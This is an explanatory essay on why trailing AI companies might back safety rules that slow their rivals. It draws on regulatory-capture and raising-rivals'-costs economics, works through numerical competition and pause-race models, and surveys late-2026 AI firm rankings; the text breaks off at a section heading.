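# When trailing companies back safety rules that would slow their rivals

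## Leading firms, trailing firms and safety rules

Safety rules take money and time to follow, and the burden is seldom equal for every firm in a market. A firm that is behind can gain from a rule that slows the firm ahead, even when the rule is a good one, so its support for the rule is hard to interpret. For example, on the morning of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. About an hour later, Elon Musk, who heads the rival company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted the essay on X and added "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

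Musk's company was behind at the time, and he had said so. In July he called Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI" in a post reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into one score, gave SpaceXAI's newest model 61 points in *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), published in August. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from early September, implies a score of 66 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

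Musk's endorsement of a safety rule is weaker evidence than the same words from someone with nothing at stake, because his firm, SpaceXAI, may profit from the rule. But whether AI development ought to slow depends on how dangerous the systems are, whether slowing reduces the danger and what would be lost by the delay, and none of these depends on who owns SpaceXAI. Other firms have commercial interests too, so ignoring everyone who has one would mean ignoring every firm on both sides. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei within the same nine hours, and a firm that opposes such a rule stands to save the cost of complying with it.

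It is also unclear what Musk's three words reveal. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, fairly complains that Musk gave up nothing by saying them, but a statement that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of either sincerity or calculation. Musk's history does not settle the matter either. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, whereas Grech recalls that Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asking for a pause.

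### Terms

The *frontier* is the most capable products or models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A *leading firm* is at the frontier of a given market on a given date. A *trailing firm* competes in the same market but is behind the leading firm on that date. Trailing firms need not be small or new. For example, SpaceX, which includes Musk's AI business, passed $2 trillion in market value when it listed its shares in June 2026.

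The *lag* is the time a trailing firm needs to reach the leading firm's present capability. A five-point gap on a test does not by itself show how long the lag is. In his essay, Amodei applies the idea to countries, arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones.

A *trigger* is the fact that brings a firm under a rule, such as the computing power it used to train a model, its revenue or the measured capability of its product. The *threshold* is the level of the trigger above which the rule applies.

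*Incidence* is how a rule's costs and delays fall on different firms and customers, which can differ a good deal from what the rule's text suggests. Suppose a law makes every developer buy a $20 million audit before it releases a model. The same audit costs 0.1% of annual revenue for a firm with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for a firm with sales of $200 million. Suppose instead that the law requires a three-month audit only for models more capable than any already on sale. The leading firm then waits three months before releasing each more capable model, while a trailing firm that only matches it doesn't wait. If the leading firm raises its prices to cover the audit, its customers pay part of the bill, and some may switch to a competitor.

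### Pauses, thresholds and liability

A *pause* is a stop in development, either for everyone or only for developers above a threshold. *Pacing*, Amodei's word, means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A pause that binds every developer keeps firms in roughly the same order, while one that binds only the most advanced lets the others keep working and can narrow the gap while it lasts. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory pause in the United States, along with a ban on the most advanced AI.

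Legislators use thresholds to exempt firms they consider too small, or too far from building a dangerous model, to justify the burden. Which firms are exempt depends on what the threshold measures. A revenue threshold would cover a very large company with a mediocre model, but a capability threshold would not. A threshold based on computing power would cover whichever firm spends most on training, which is often the leader, but it can also cover a firm spending heavily to catch up.

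A *liability regime* is the set of rules that determine who pays when a product causes harm. It burdens firms through lawsuits and insurance premiums rather than a fixed schedule of duties. This burden tends to grow with the number of users, since more use brings more accidents, and with the assets a claimant can hope to recover. A law with the same wording for all developers may therefore mostly burden the firm with the most customers. But one large judgment could also bankrupt a small firm while barely affecting a rich one.

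### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists, and rivals' costs

The best-known economic account of why firms favour regulation is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and that regulators would often slow the growth of new firms on its behalf. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed best with railways over short distances, so he expected railways to press hardest for low limits in states where their hauls were short. The limits did tend to be lower in those states.

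*Regulatory capture*, the term that grew up around this work, means that an industry or firm steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture has to show that the firm influenced the rule and that the public was worse served as a result, not only that the firm gained. Stigler wrote mostly about whole industries, but firms within an industry can have conflicting interests, and a rule that suits one may seriously handicap another.

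Bruce Yandle, an economist of regulation, described in 1983 how people with commercial and moral motives can end up supporting the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on religious grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors one day a week. Politicians could serve both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons. Yandle argued that a rule with both kinds of backer should be more likely to succeed than a rule with one, partly because the sincere supporters keep watching its enforcement. He also thought that such coalitions produce worse laws than the public could have had. A surtax on Sunday sales might have cut drinking as much as the ban did, and the money would have gone to the state instead of the bootleggers.

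In a 2014 book, Yandle and the present-day economist Adam Smith distinguished four versions of the "bootleggers and Baptists" story. The firm may borrow moral language where no organised moral movement exists. The firm and the movement may want the same rule without any contact between them, or the firm may fund the movement. In the most elaborate version, politicians put the coalition together themselves. The distinction is useful because only some of these versions involve deceit. The story is less secure as a general theory. Writers have applied it to nearly every alliance behind American regulation in recent decades, from clean air to wine, but no one has tested it systematically, and it can't be used to distinguish good laws from bad ones because it fits both.

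The Sunday ban helped the bootlegger because it closed the legal shop while he kept selling. A trailing firm below a rule's threshold is in a similar position, except that it stays within the law. The story fits AI badly in another respect, because Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers were different people, while an AI company or a single executive may have both a sincere safety concern and a commercial interest in the same rule. This is known as *mixed motives*.

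A firm can gain commercially by making its competitors' production slower or more expensive instead of improving its own. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this *raising rivals' costs* in a 1983 paper. The firm need not drive a competitor out of the market, and it may even accept higher costs itself if the competitor's costs rise by enough more. It can therefore gain from a rule that it would also have to obey, which weakens a common defence of self-interested proposals, that the rule would bind the firm too. For example, SpaceXAI would have to slow down under a general pacing agreement, but it might still gain if Anthropic had to slow down more.

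### The familiar charge and its reverse

When AI companies ask for regulation, critics usually suspect the leaders' motives. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* points out that the first three firms to publish regulatory plans in 2026 already had the lawyers, security teams and Washington contacts that a heavy certification process requires, while startups did not. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar worry that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the largest developers just as others were trying to catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

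EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* suggests other motives. Costly standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A voluntary slowdown might also prevent a stricter law and give overstretched companies time to earn back what they had spent. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also looks to what the companies sell for an explanation. These incentives are plausible, but they are not evidence that a company acted on them, and most would exist whether or not the safety case was sound.

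A less familiar charge is that a trailing firm backs a rule because it will slow the leader. A leading firm that wants to keep newcomers out should prefer licences and fixed compliance costs, with few exemptions, while a trailing firm that wants to catch up should prefer a threshold just above its own position, or liability that grows with the number of users. The text of a proposal is therefore some evidence of whose interest it serves, but the evidence is limited, because a legislator who cared only about safety could also choose a high threshold on the ground that the most capable models are the most dangerous.

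A firm in the middle can gain both from rules that slow the firms ahead of it and from rules that shut out those behind. SpaceXAI was in this position in September, behind Anthropic and well ahead of most startups. Outsiders can't tell from a firm's support for "pacing" in general which kind of rule it has in mind, and Berkowitz notes that the four companies had yet to show that they meant the same thing by "slow".

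### Who leads and who trails in AI in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in AI models at the end of 2026, with Google close behind. SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese developers trail on most general measures. The order at the top is unstable, however. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in a revised version of its index with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's best model at 57 and Google's at 50. In the first week of November, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon led with 60 points to Anthropic's 59, Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. A rule written to restrain the leader of late October would by then have restrained a trailing firm. By 17 November, Anthropic was first again with Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI was second, according to Artificial Analysis in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*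 (2026).

Rankings also change with the test. In early September, Artificial Analysis scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The research group Epoch AI, which combines a different set of tests, put Astra ahead, 166 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead, 167 to 164. Whether Amodei spoke for the leading firm therefore depends on which index is used.

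The disagreement persisted in late November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the two companies' best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test of 206 professional tasks, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first but did poorly at software engineering. Firms that trail overall can still lead on individual tests. Six models, including one from Meta and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shared first place across the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' October index.

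SpaceXAI's position also changed. In August its score matched that of OpenAI's best model, two points behind Anthropic's. In October it had no model in the top six of the revised index. The revision changed the tests, so the two results do not measure a decline precisely. Such a change can have a large effect. For example, the best model in the open-weight group, whose developers let others download their models or plan to, was 3 points behind the leader on the old version of the index and 12 points behind on the new one.

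These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. According to OpenAI figures relayed by Parekh, the company has an unreleased model that predicts text better than anything it sells. The best models are therefore somewhat more capable than the published scores show, and outsiders cannot say with confidence which firm leads.

Firms rank differently again when they are compared on something other than their models. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in annualised revenue in late November, with $81 billion to OpenAI's roughly $70 billion, on Parekh's figures. According to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, Amazon still has a strong lead in cloud computing, the renting out of data-centre capacity, in a market worth $168 billion a quarter, although its share fell by three percentage points in a year while Google's rose by three. But no model from Amazon, or from Nvidia, the dominant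 seller of AI chips, came first in any of the nine October tests. A pause might help such a company's model business catch up but hurt its much larger business of supplying computing power to others.

SpaceX is now in a similar position. It and Anthropic both joined the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. In his July post Musk promised never to "cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", which implies that Anthropic depended on him for something. If that was computing power, a slower Anthropic would compete less with his models but also buy less from his data centres.

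## Economic models: when a rule helps the firm behind

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising a competitor's costs with the older tactic of selling at a loss until the competitor gives up. A competitor with higher costs soon produces less, so the price rises and the first firm gains at once. The firm doesn't need large cash reserves. Its threat to raise costs is also more believable than a threat to sell at a loss, because the firm profits from carrying it out.

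Regulation is one of the methods they list. A compulsory product standard, for example, may exclude competitors while costing its sponsor almost nothing. In other cases the sponsor's costs rise too. They cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of *Pennington*, an American court case about large coal companies that allegedly arranged high wages for the whole industry. The large companies also had to pay those wages, but they relied more on machinery than their small competitors did, so their costs rose less.

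### Salop and Scheffman's test

The model has one large firm and many small ones. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The large firm serves the remaining customers. Suppose a rule raises the cost of each extra unit for the small firms. They then supply less at any given price, so the large firm can sell the same output as before at a higher price. The rule also raises the large firm's average cost. If the price of that output rises by more than its average cost does, the large firm's profit increases even if it keeps its output the same, and adjusting its output can only add to the gain.

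The price does not rise by the full increase in the small firms' costs, because some customers stop buying. In this model the fraction that reaches the price, with the large firm's output held fixed, is

1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

where ε is the percentage fall in purchases when the price rises by 1%, εₛ is the percentage rise in the small firms' supply for the same price change, and σ is the large firm's share of the market. If ε and εₛ are both 1 and the large firm has half the market, the fraction is one-third. A rule that adds 15 to the small firms' cost per extra unit then raises the price by about 5, and the large firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 5.

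The strategy fails if the sponsor's own costs rise too much, or if customers can switch to an equally good substitute at a fixed price. Competitors may profit from the rule too, at their customers' expense, if newcomers cannot enter, demand is insensitive to price, and the rule raises the cost of extra units by more than it raises average cost. The price can then rise by more than any firm's average cost does. An industry may therefore support a rule unanimously for commercial reasons.

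The 1983 paper deals with a dominant firm that holds back small competitors. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman 1986), a working paper published as a journal article in 1987, extended the argument to sponsoring firms with no power over the price. Even a very small firm benefits when other firms' higher costs push the price up. The theory is therefore relevant to trailing firms. However, the competitors in the model are small price-takers, whereas a trailing AI company faces a large leader. A model of a market with two large firms fits that case better.

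### A worked example

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs the leading firm 10 and the trailing firm 30. This cost gap can also represent a difference in quality, since the results are the same if both firms have a unit cost of 30 and customers will pay 20 more for the leader's version.

Each firm chooses the output that maximises its profit, given what the other produces:

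leader's output = (90 − trailing firm's output) / 2

trailing firm's output = (70 − leader's output) / 2

Both equations hold when the leader produces 36.7 units and the trailing firm 16.7. The price is 46.7, so the leader earns 36.7 per unit and the trailing firm 16.7. Their profits are about 1,344 and 278.

If a safety rule adds 15 to the leader's unit cost but not to the trailing firm's, the leader cuts its output to 26.7 units, the trailing firm expands to 21.7, and the price rises to 51.7. The leader's profit falls to 711, while the trailing firm's rises by 192 to 469, even though it hasn't improved its product or reduced its costs.

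If the rule adds 15 to both firms' unit costs, the leader's profit is 1,003 and the trailing firm's is 136. Both earn less than with no rule, and the trailing firm loses half its profit, but the leader earns much more than when the rule covered it alone. A leader facing a targeted proposal therefore has a commercial reason to ask legislators to regulate everyone, in addition to any concern about safety.

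Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, observe that the traditional theory has concentrated on costs that vary with output. If the rule instead imposes a fixed cost of 300 on each firm, such as a licence or an annual audit, the trailing firm's profit of 278 does not cover it and the firm leaves. The leader becomes a monopolist, raises the price to 55 and earns about 1,725 after paying the 300, which is 381 more than it earned with no rule. A fixed cost of 250 would have left prices and outputs unchanged and reduced each firm's profit by 250. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) also distinguishes a cost shared by all AI suppliers from a cost that falls on one supplier or a fixed cost large enough to change which firms take part.

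The table adds a fourth rule, which costs the leader 15 per unit and the trailing firm 5. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what customers were willing to pay and what they did pay. Market surplus is buyers' surplus plus both firms' profits.

| Rule | Price | Leader's profit | Trailing firm's profit | Buyers' surplus | Fall in market surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,344 | 278 | 1,422 | – |
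| 15 per unit on the leader | 51.7 | 711 | 469 | 1,168 | 696 |
| 15 on the leader, 5 on the trailing firm | 53.3 | 803 | 336 | 1,089 | 817 |
| 15 per unit on both | 56.7 | 1,003 | 136 | 939 | 967 |
| Fixed cost of 300 on both | 55.0 | 1,725 | 0 (leaves) | 1,013 | 307 |

### The two-to-one condition

Solving the two equations for any pair of unit costs gives

trailing firm's output = (100 − 2 × its own unit cost + leader's unit cost) / 3

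and the trailing firm's profit is the square of this output. Each extra unit of cost on the leader raises the trailing firm's output by one-third, while each extra unit of its own cost lowers it by two-thirds. So as long as both firms stay in the market, the trailing firm gains only if the leader's unit cost rises by more than twice as much as its own.

If the rule raises the leader's cost by 15 per unit, the trailing firm breaks even when its own cost rises by 7.5 per unit. Salop and Scheffman's test gives the same answer. If the trailing firm keeps its output fixed, the leader responds to its higher cost by cutting output by 7.5, which raises the price by 7.5. The trailing firm gains if its average cost rises by less than that.

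The trailing firm therefore still gains when it pays 5 and the leader pays 15. Checking the condition for a real law requires the firms' compliance costs per unit as well as the law's wording. A rule that adds the same cost per unit for every firm never satisfies the condition, so a trailing firm that supports one is either acting against its commercial interest or expecting a benefit that the model omits.

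The condition doesn't depend on the firms' starting costs, so it's the same for a firm just behind the leader and one far behind. Starting costs do affect the size of the gain, which is largest for a firm close behind the leader. A trailing firm with a unit cost of 50 instead of 30 would gain only about 58 from the targeted rule, because it sells fewer units at the higher price.

The two-to-one ratio holds for any number of trailing firms, provided that their costs all rise equally and none leaves the market. If there are two leaders and the rule raises their costs equally, the ratio falls to 1.5 to one, because the price then responds to both leaders' costs. The ratio also depends on the price falling in a straight line as output grows.

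### Adding harm to outsiders

The example so far covers only buyers and sellers. Under the targeted rule the leader loses 633, buyers lose 254 and the trailing firm gains 192, so market surplus falls by about 696. The leader's spending on compliance accounts for 400 of this (15 on each of 26.7 units). The rest comes from lower total output and from moving some production to the firm with higher costs.

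If the 15 were a fee paid to the government rather than spending on tests and staff, the public would receive the 400 and the net loss would be only 296. Salop and Scheffman make a similar distinction for input prices, where part of a firm's higher cost is income for its suppliers. Lobbying would add to the loss. The leader would spend up to 633 to stop the rule, more than three times the most the trailing firm would spend to get it.

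Now suppose the product can injure people who neither buy nor sell it. Salop and Scheffman's calculation of social welfare has a term for effects outside the market, but they expected it to be unimportant for most regulation unless firms used up substantial resources influencing the regulator. Those outside effects may be the entire reason for a safety rule. The targeted rule is worth having only if it prevents more than 696 of harm.

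Society loses 496 on balance if the rule prevents harm worth 200, and gains 1,304 if it prevents harm worth 2,000. The trailing firm gains 192 and the leader loses 633 in both cases, so neither figure shows whether the rule is good or bad.

The firms' preferences are also a poor guide to which rule to choose. Suppose that each of the three main rules, the targeted one, the uniform one and the fixed cost, would prevent harm worth 800. The uniform rule would cost 967, more than the harm it prevented. The targeted rule would be worthwhile at 696, and the fixed cost would be the best of the three at 307, even though it bankrupts the trailing firm and leaves the leader with a monopoly. This ranking depends on the numbers chosen, and a fixed cost that drove out a more efficient firm could do much more damage.

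If harm depends on how much each firm sells, the targeted rule can increase total harm. Under the rule, the leader sells 10 fewer units but the trailing firm sells 5 more, so total sales fall by only 5. Total harm rises if each of the trailing firm's units does more than twice as much harm as each of the leader's, unless the rule also makes the leader's product safer. A legislator who wants to restrain only the leader therefore needs to know how safe the trailing firm's product is.

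### A model in which safety depends on whom the rule covers

In the example above, the harm prevented was a number added at the end. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which the firms decide how safe the product will be. The two firms are business partners instead of competitors. A developer creates a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The developer first sets the product's level of safety, which the specialist can then raise but not lower. A safer product earns more, and the firms share the revenue.

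In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each firm earns 3/16, or about 0.19.

Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already meets. The developer can now add no safety and leave the specialist to reach 0.49 alone. The specialist will do so because it still makes a profit of about 0.005, whereas it would make nothing by giving up. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

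The fall in safety can be larger. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Letting the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule doesn't solve the problem. In the worked example by Laufer and colleagues, safety again ends at 0.49 and the developer takes all the profit. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 does raise safety, but the developer then does just enough to keep the specialist from giving up.

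A rule that covers both firms works better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 3/16 to 1/4. The firms would not do this voluntarily, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75. The developer can foresee this, so it invests less. The rule solves this problem by making both contributions compulsory.

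Firms may therefore ask for regulation to bind a partner, and everyone may benefit. But a developer could also gain by persuading legislators to regulate only the companies that use its models, even as the products become less safe. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), Laufer compares this to food inspection. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks.

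The result does not depend on the particular numbers. In the version of *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) let the firms invest in performance as well as safety. They proved that at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs follow this squared form and both firms would invest in both qualities without regulation. A weak rule sets a minimum no higher than the safety level the firms would have reached anyway. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in the model.

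It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In one set of 49,686 simulated games, the rules that backfired fell in a narrow range and had modest effects, while rules that helped both firms covered a wider range. The 2026 paper presents its findings as proof that such outcomes can occur, and it does not measure the effects of any actual law. It gives legislators good reason to ask how developers will respond to a law that covers only their customers, but not to assume that such a law will fail.

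The model also has no trailing firm. In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues listed competition among several developers or several specialists as an open question. A developer that neglected safety might lose specialists to a competitor, which would weaken the effect. But if all the developers neglected safety and expected the specialists to make up for it, competition might not help.

### What the models leave out

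The firms in all these models care only about profit. A trailing firm that also fears a disaster may support the same rule as one that doesn't, so the models can't show whether a firm's motives are mixed. They also can't show how much harm a rule prevents. That estimate has to come from evidence about the technology.

The example also assumes that firms compete by choosing quantities, which is reasonable when they must build capacity, such as data centres, before they can sell. If they competed only on price with identical products, the leader would charge just under 30 and the trailing firm would sell nothing. A rule that added 15 to the leader's unit cost would raise it to 25, still below the trailing firm's 30, so the trailing firm would gain nothing. It would gain only if the rule added more than 20. Real products differ, so the AI market probably falls somewhere between these cases,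 and the two-to-one ratio is not a measurement of that market.

The example also assumes that customers can switch suppliers for free. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) instead models AI customers as partly locked in to their suppliers, which gives those suppliers power over them. If customers cannot easily leave the leader, a rule that raises the leader's costs may bring the trailing firm few new sales, at least at first.

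The models also cover only a single period, in which firms can't learn from experience, raise money or catch up, so they can't properly represent a pause. Other models deal with the speed of development and the risk of a disaster that would hurt every firm. Liability is also hard to represent in the single-period models, because a firm too poor to pay damages may ignore part of the harm it causes.

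Salop and Scheffman acknowledged that their model leaves out the target's response. A leader facing a costly rule might redesign its product so that the rule doesn't apply, or lobby to extend the rule to the trailing firm. In the worked example, that extension would add 292 to the leader's profit and turn the trailing firm's gain of 192 into a loss of 142.

Finally, the two firms in the model have no other dealings, whereas a real trailing firm may also sell computing power to the leader. If the trailing firm earned 5 for every unit the leader produced, it would lose 50 when the targeted rule cut the leader's output by 10 units, about a quarter of what it gained as a competitor.

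## Models of races: what a pause does to the gap

Unlike the cost models, models of a pause have to track firms over time. The simplest one needs only the length of the lag and the number of months each firm stops work.

### A six-month lag

Suppose two firms develop AI at the same speed and one is six months behind. If a safety rule stops only the leader for four months, the lag falls to two months. If the rule stops both firms, the lag is still six months when they resume. The leader loses four months of work in either case.

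Other rules would slow development repeatedly, and proposals for AI have included waits of 60 to 90 days. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to build, and a developer above some threshold must wait 90 days (about three months) after finishing a model before releasing it and starting on the next. The leader released its first model in month 0, and the trailing firm released an equal one in month 6. The rule covers the leader from the second generation on. The table shows the month of each later release, depending on when the trailing firm reaches the threshold.

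| Generation | Leader | Trailing firm, never covered | Trailing firm, covered from the third generation | Trailing firm, covered from the second generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 18 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
| Fourth | 27 | 24 | 30 | 33 |

If the trailing firm stays below the threshold, the rule closes the gap in two generations and puts that firm three months ahead by the fourth. If the firm reaches the threshold after its second model, the lag stays at three months. If the rule covers its second model too, the lag never changes.

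The result therefore depends on what triggers the rule. If the trigger is a fixed level of capability, a rule that covers the leader's second model also covers the trailing firm's equal model six months later, so it delays both firms equally. The gap closes only if the trailing firm can catch up without reaching the threshold. This could happen if the threshold is based on revenue, or if it is based on computing power and the trailing firm needs less of it to train an equal model. If the rule covers only models more capable than any on sale, the gap closes by the third generation and stays closed, since both firms must then wait before releasing the fourth.

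A wait that delays only the release has a smaller effect. If the leader starts building its next model during the 90 days, each of its models comes out three months late, but the delays don't accumulate. The lag between the firms' products falls to three months and remains there, while the lag between the models they have built stays at six months.

### When the trailing firm learns from the leader

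The example assumes that the trailing firm would progress just as fast if the leader stopped. But a firm that studies the leader's products, or trains its models on their outputs, would soon have less to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries, and the same equations can describe two firms:

trailing side's speed = a + δ × gap

Here a is the speed of its own research and δ is the fraction of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, which economists call diffusion. If the leader halts and a stays constant, the trailing side catches up after

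ln(1 + δ × gap / a) / δ months.

Gan adopts a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a follower about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a halted leader. That assumption implies that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, though nobody has measured this share directly.

With these figures, a four-month stop by the leader alone reduces the gap, measured in months of the leader's normal progress, to about 2.9 months instead of two. Once the leader resumes, the gap widens again towards six months, because the trailing firm could match the leader's speed only while it had six months' worth of know-how to copy. The repeated 90-day wait cuts the leader's average speed by a third, and the gap settles at about 3.5 months instead of closing. In the constant-speed model, a leader that moves at least as fast as the trailing side's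 own research keeps its lead.

A firm that depends on copying therefore has less to gain from the leader's pause than one with strong research of its own. The copying firm may still gain from a general stop that bans research but permits copying. In the example, four months of copying alone would reduce the gap to about 3.5 months.

A mutual pause that bans both keeps the capability gap constant, but the time needed to close it may still fall. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The later it cheated, the less time the leader would have to discover the breach and respond, so inspections would have to become more frequent and expensive. After month 18.9 in the main example,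 inspection costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, though that date depends on payoffs Gan chose for illustration. The problem is greater between near equals, since a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months if it cheated at the start.

In the model, a pause by the leader alone reduces the danger much more if the danger ends when either country completes its development. In that case, the assumed chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, and a 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29%, almost as low as the 27% for a mutual pause of the same length. If the follower continues to create risk until it finishes too, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

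A badly designed rule on the leader can increase the overall risk of catastrophe. One rule Gan tested, a monthly limit on the leader's risk, reduced the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if the follower is ignored. With the follower racing, it raised the combined chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slowed the leader mainly at high capability, where the follower could then catch up, and the model assumes the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

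### Why a leader might slow down voluntarily

A leading firm that slows down alone gives up part of its lead, but it may still gain if racing could cause a disaster that ruins both it and its rival. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government rule.

The paper's model has two firms, each of which chooses a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety level, which represents safety research and the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The paper calls this level the safety threshold, but it is unrelated to thresholds in laws.

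While the more capable firm is at or below the safety level, there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can occur at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

e^(α × own capability − β × competitor's capability)

where α is larger than β, so equal progress by both firms raises both firms' profits. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms value future profits less than present ones.

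In the pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety level, which may be zero, and then holds back until the safety level or the trailing firm catches up. Firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at speed g. If they are level with each other but slightly above the safety level, both pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, both race, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued risk. This is an equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own.

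One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at one-half. The leader starts exactly at the safety level, with a small lead of 0.1. If both firms race forever, each firm's expected discounted profit is 0.345 times its initial profit rate. If the leader instead slows to the speed at which the safety level rises until the trailing firm draws level, and both then advance together, the model's formulas give 0.370 for the leader, a gain of 7%, and 0.469 for the trailing firm, a gain of 36%. If both had slowed at once and kept the original gap, each would have earned 0.400, a gain of 16%.

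Avoiding the disaster is worth 16% to each firm. The trailing firm gains more because it also catches up, and the leader gains less because it loses its lead. A trailing firm may ask the leader to slow down to avoid the disaster, to catch up, or both, and its request would be the same in each case.

The leader's willingness to wait also depends on the size of the gap. With these numbers, slowing down at once leaves the leader better off than racing forever only if its initial lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, it would have to hold back for too long.

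Fudenberg and Koh find three regions of risk, divided by two cutoffs for the "effective hazard" of racing from the safety level. The effective hazard is the constant disaster rate that would reduce the value of a race by as much as the actual danger does. A firm that races instead of matching the speed of safety adds 1 − g to its speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. If only one races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff. In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

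Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety will not keep pace with it forever. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. The example, with an effective hazard of 0.9, falls in this range. Both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader that slowed down while its competitor raced regardless would earn 0.340 instead of 0.345. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because the leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its competitor never did. Faster safety progress, greater risk and more patient firms all favour pacing.

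The case for an agreement or a rule is strongest in the middle region, where each firm would slow down if it could rely on the other to do the same. Racing could still be bad for the public in the low region, where firms will not pace voluntarily, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses of others.

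Pausing only the leader looks better in this model than in Gan's, because here only the more capable firm creates risk. The trailing firm can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. But if a trailing firm is careless enough to cause a disaster with a weaker AI model, its race to catch up also adds to the danger.

Firms can also sustain pacing by each threatening to race if the other breaks the arrangement, but each must be able to see what the other has built. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the competitor can't observe it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before the other responds. Whatever the delay, firms cannot sustain pacing in the low-risk region and can in the high-risk region. In between, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Evaluators from an outside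 testing organisation such as METR, permanently based inside the companies, could help by reporting progress before release.

### The prize for arriving first

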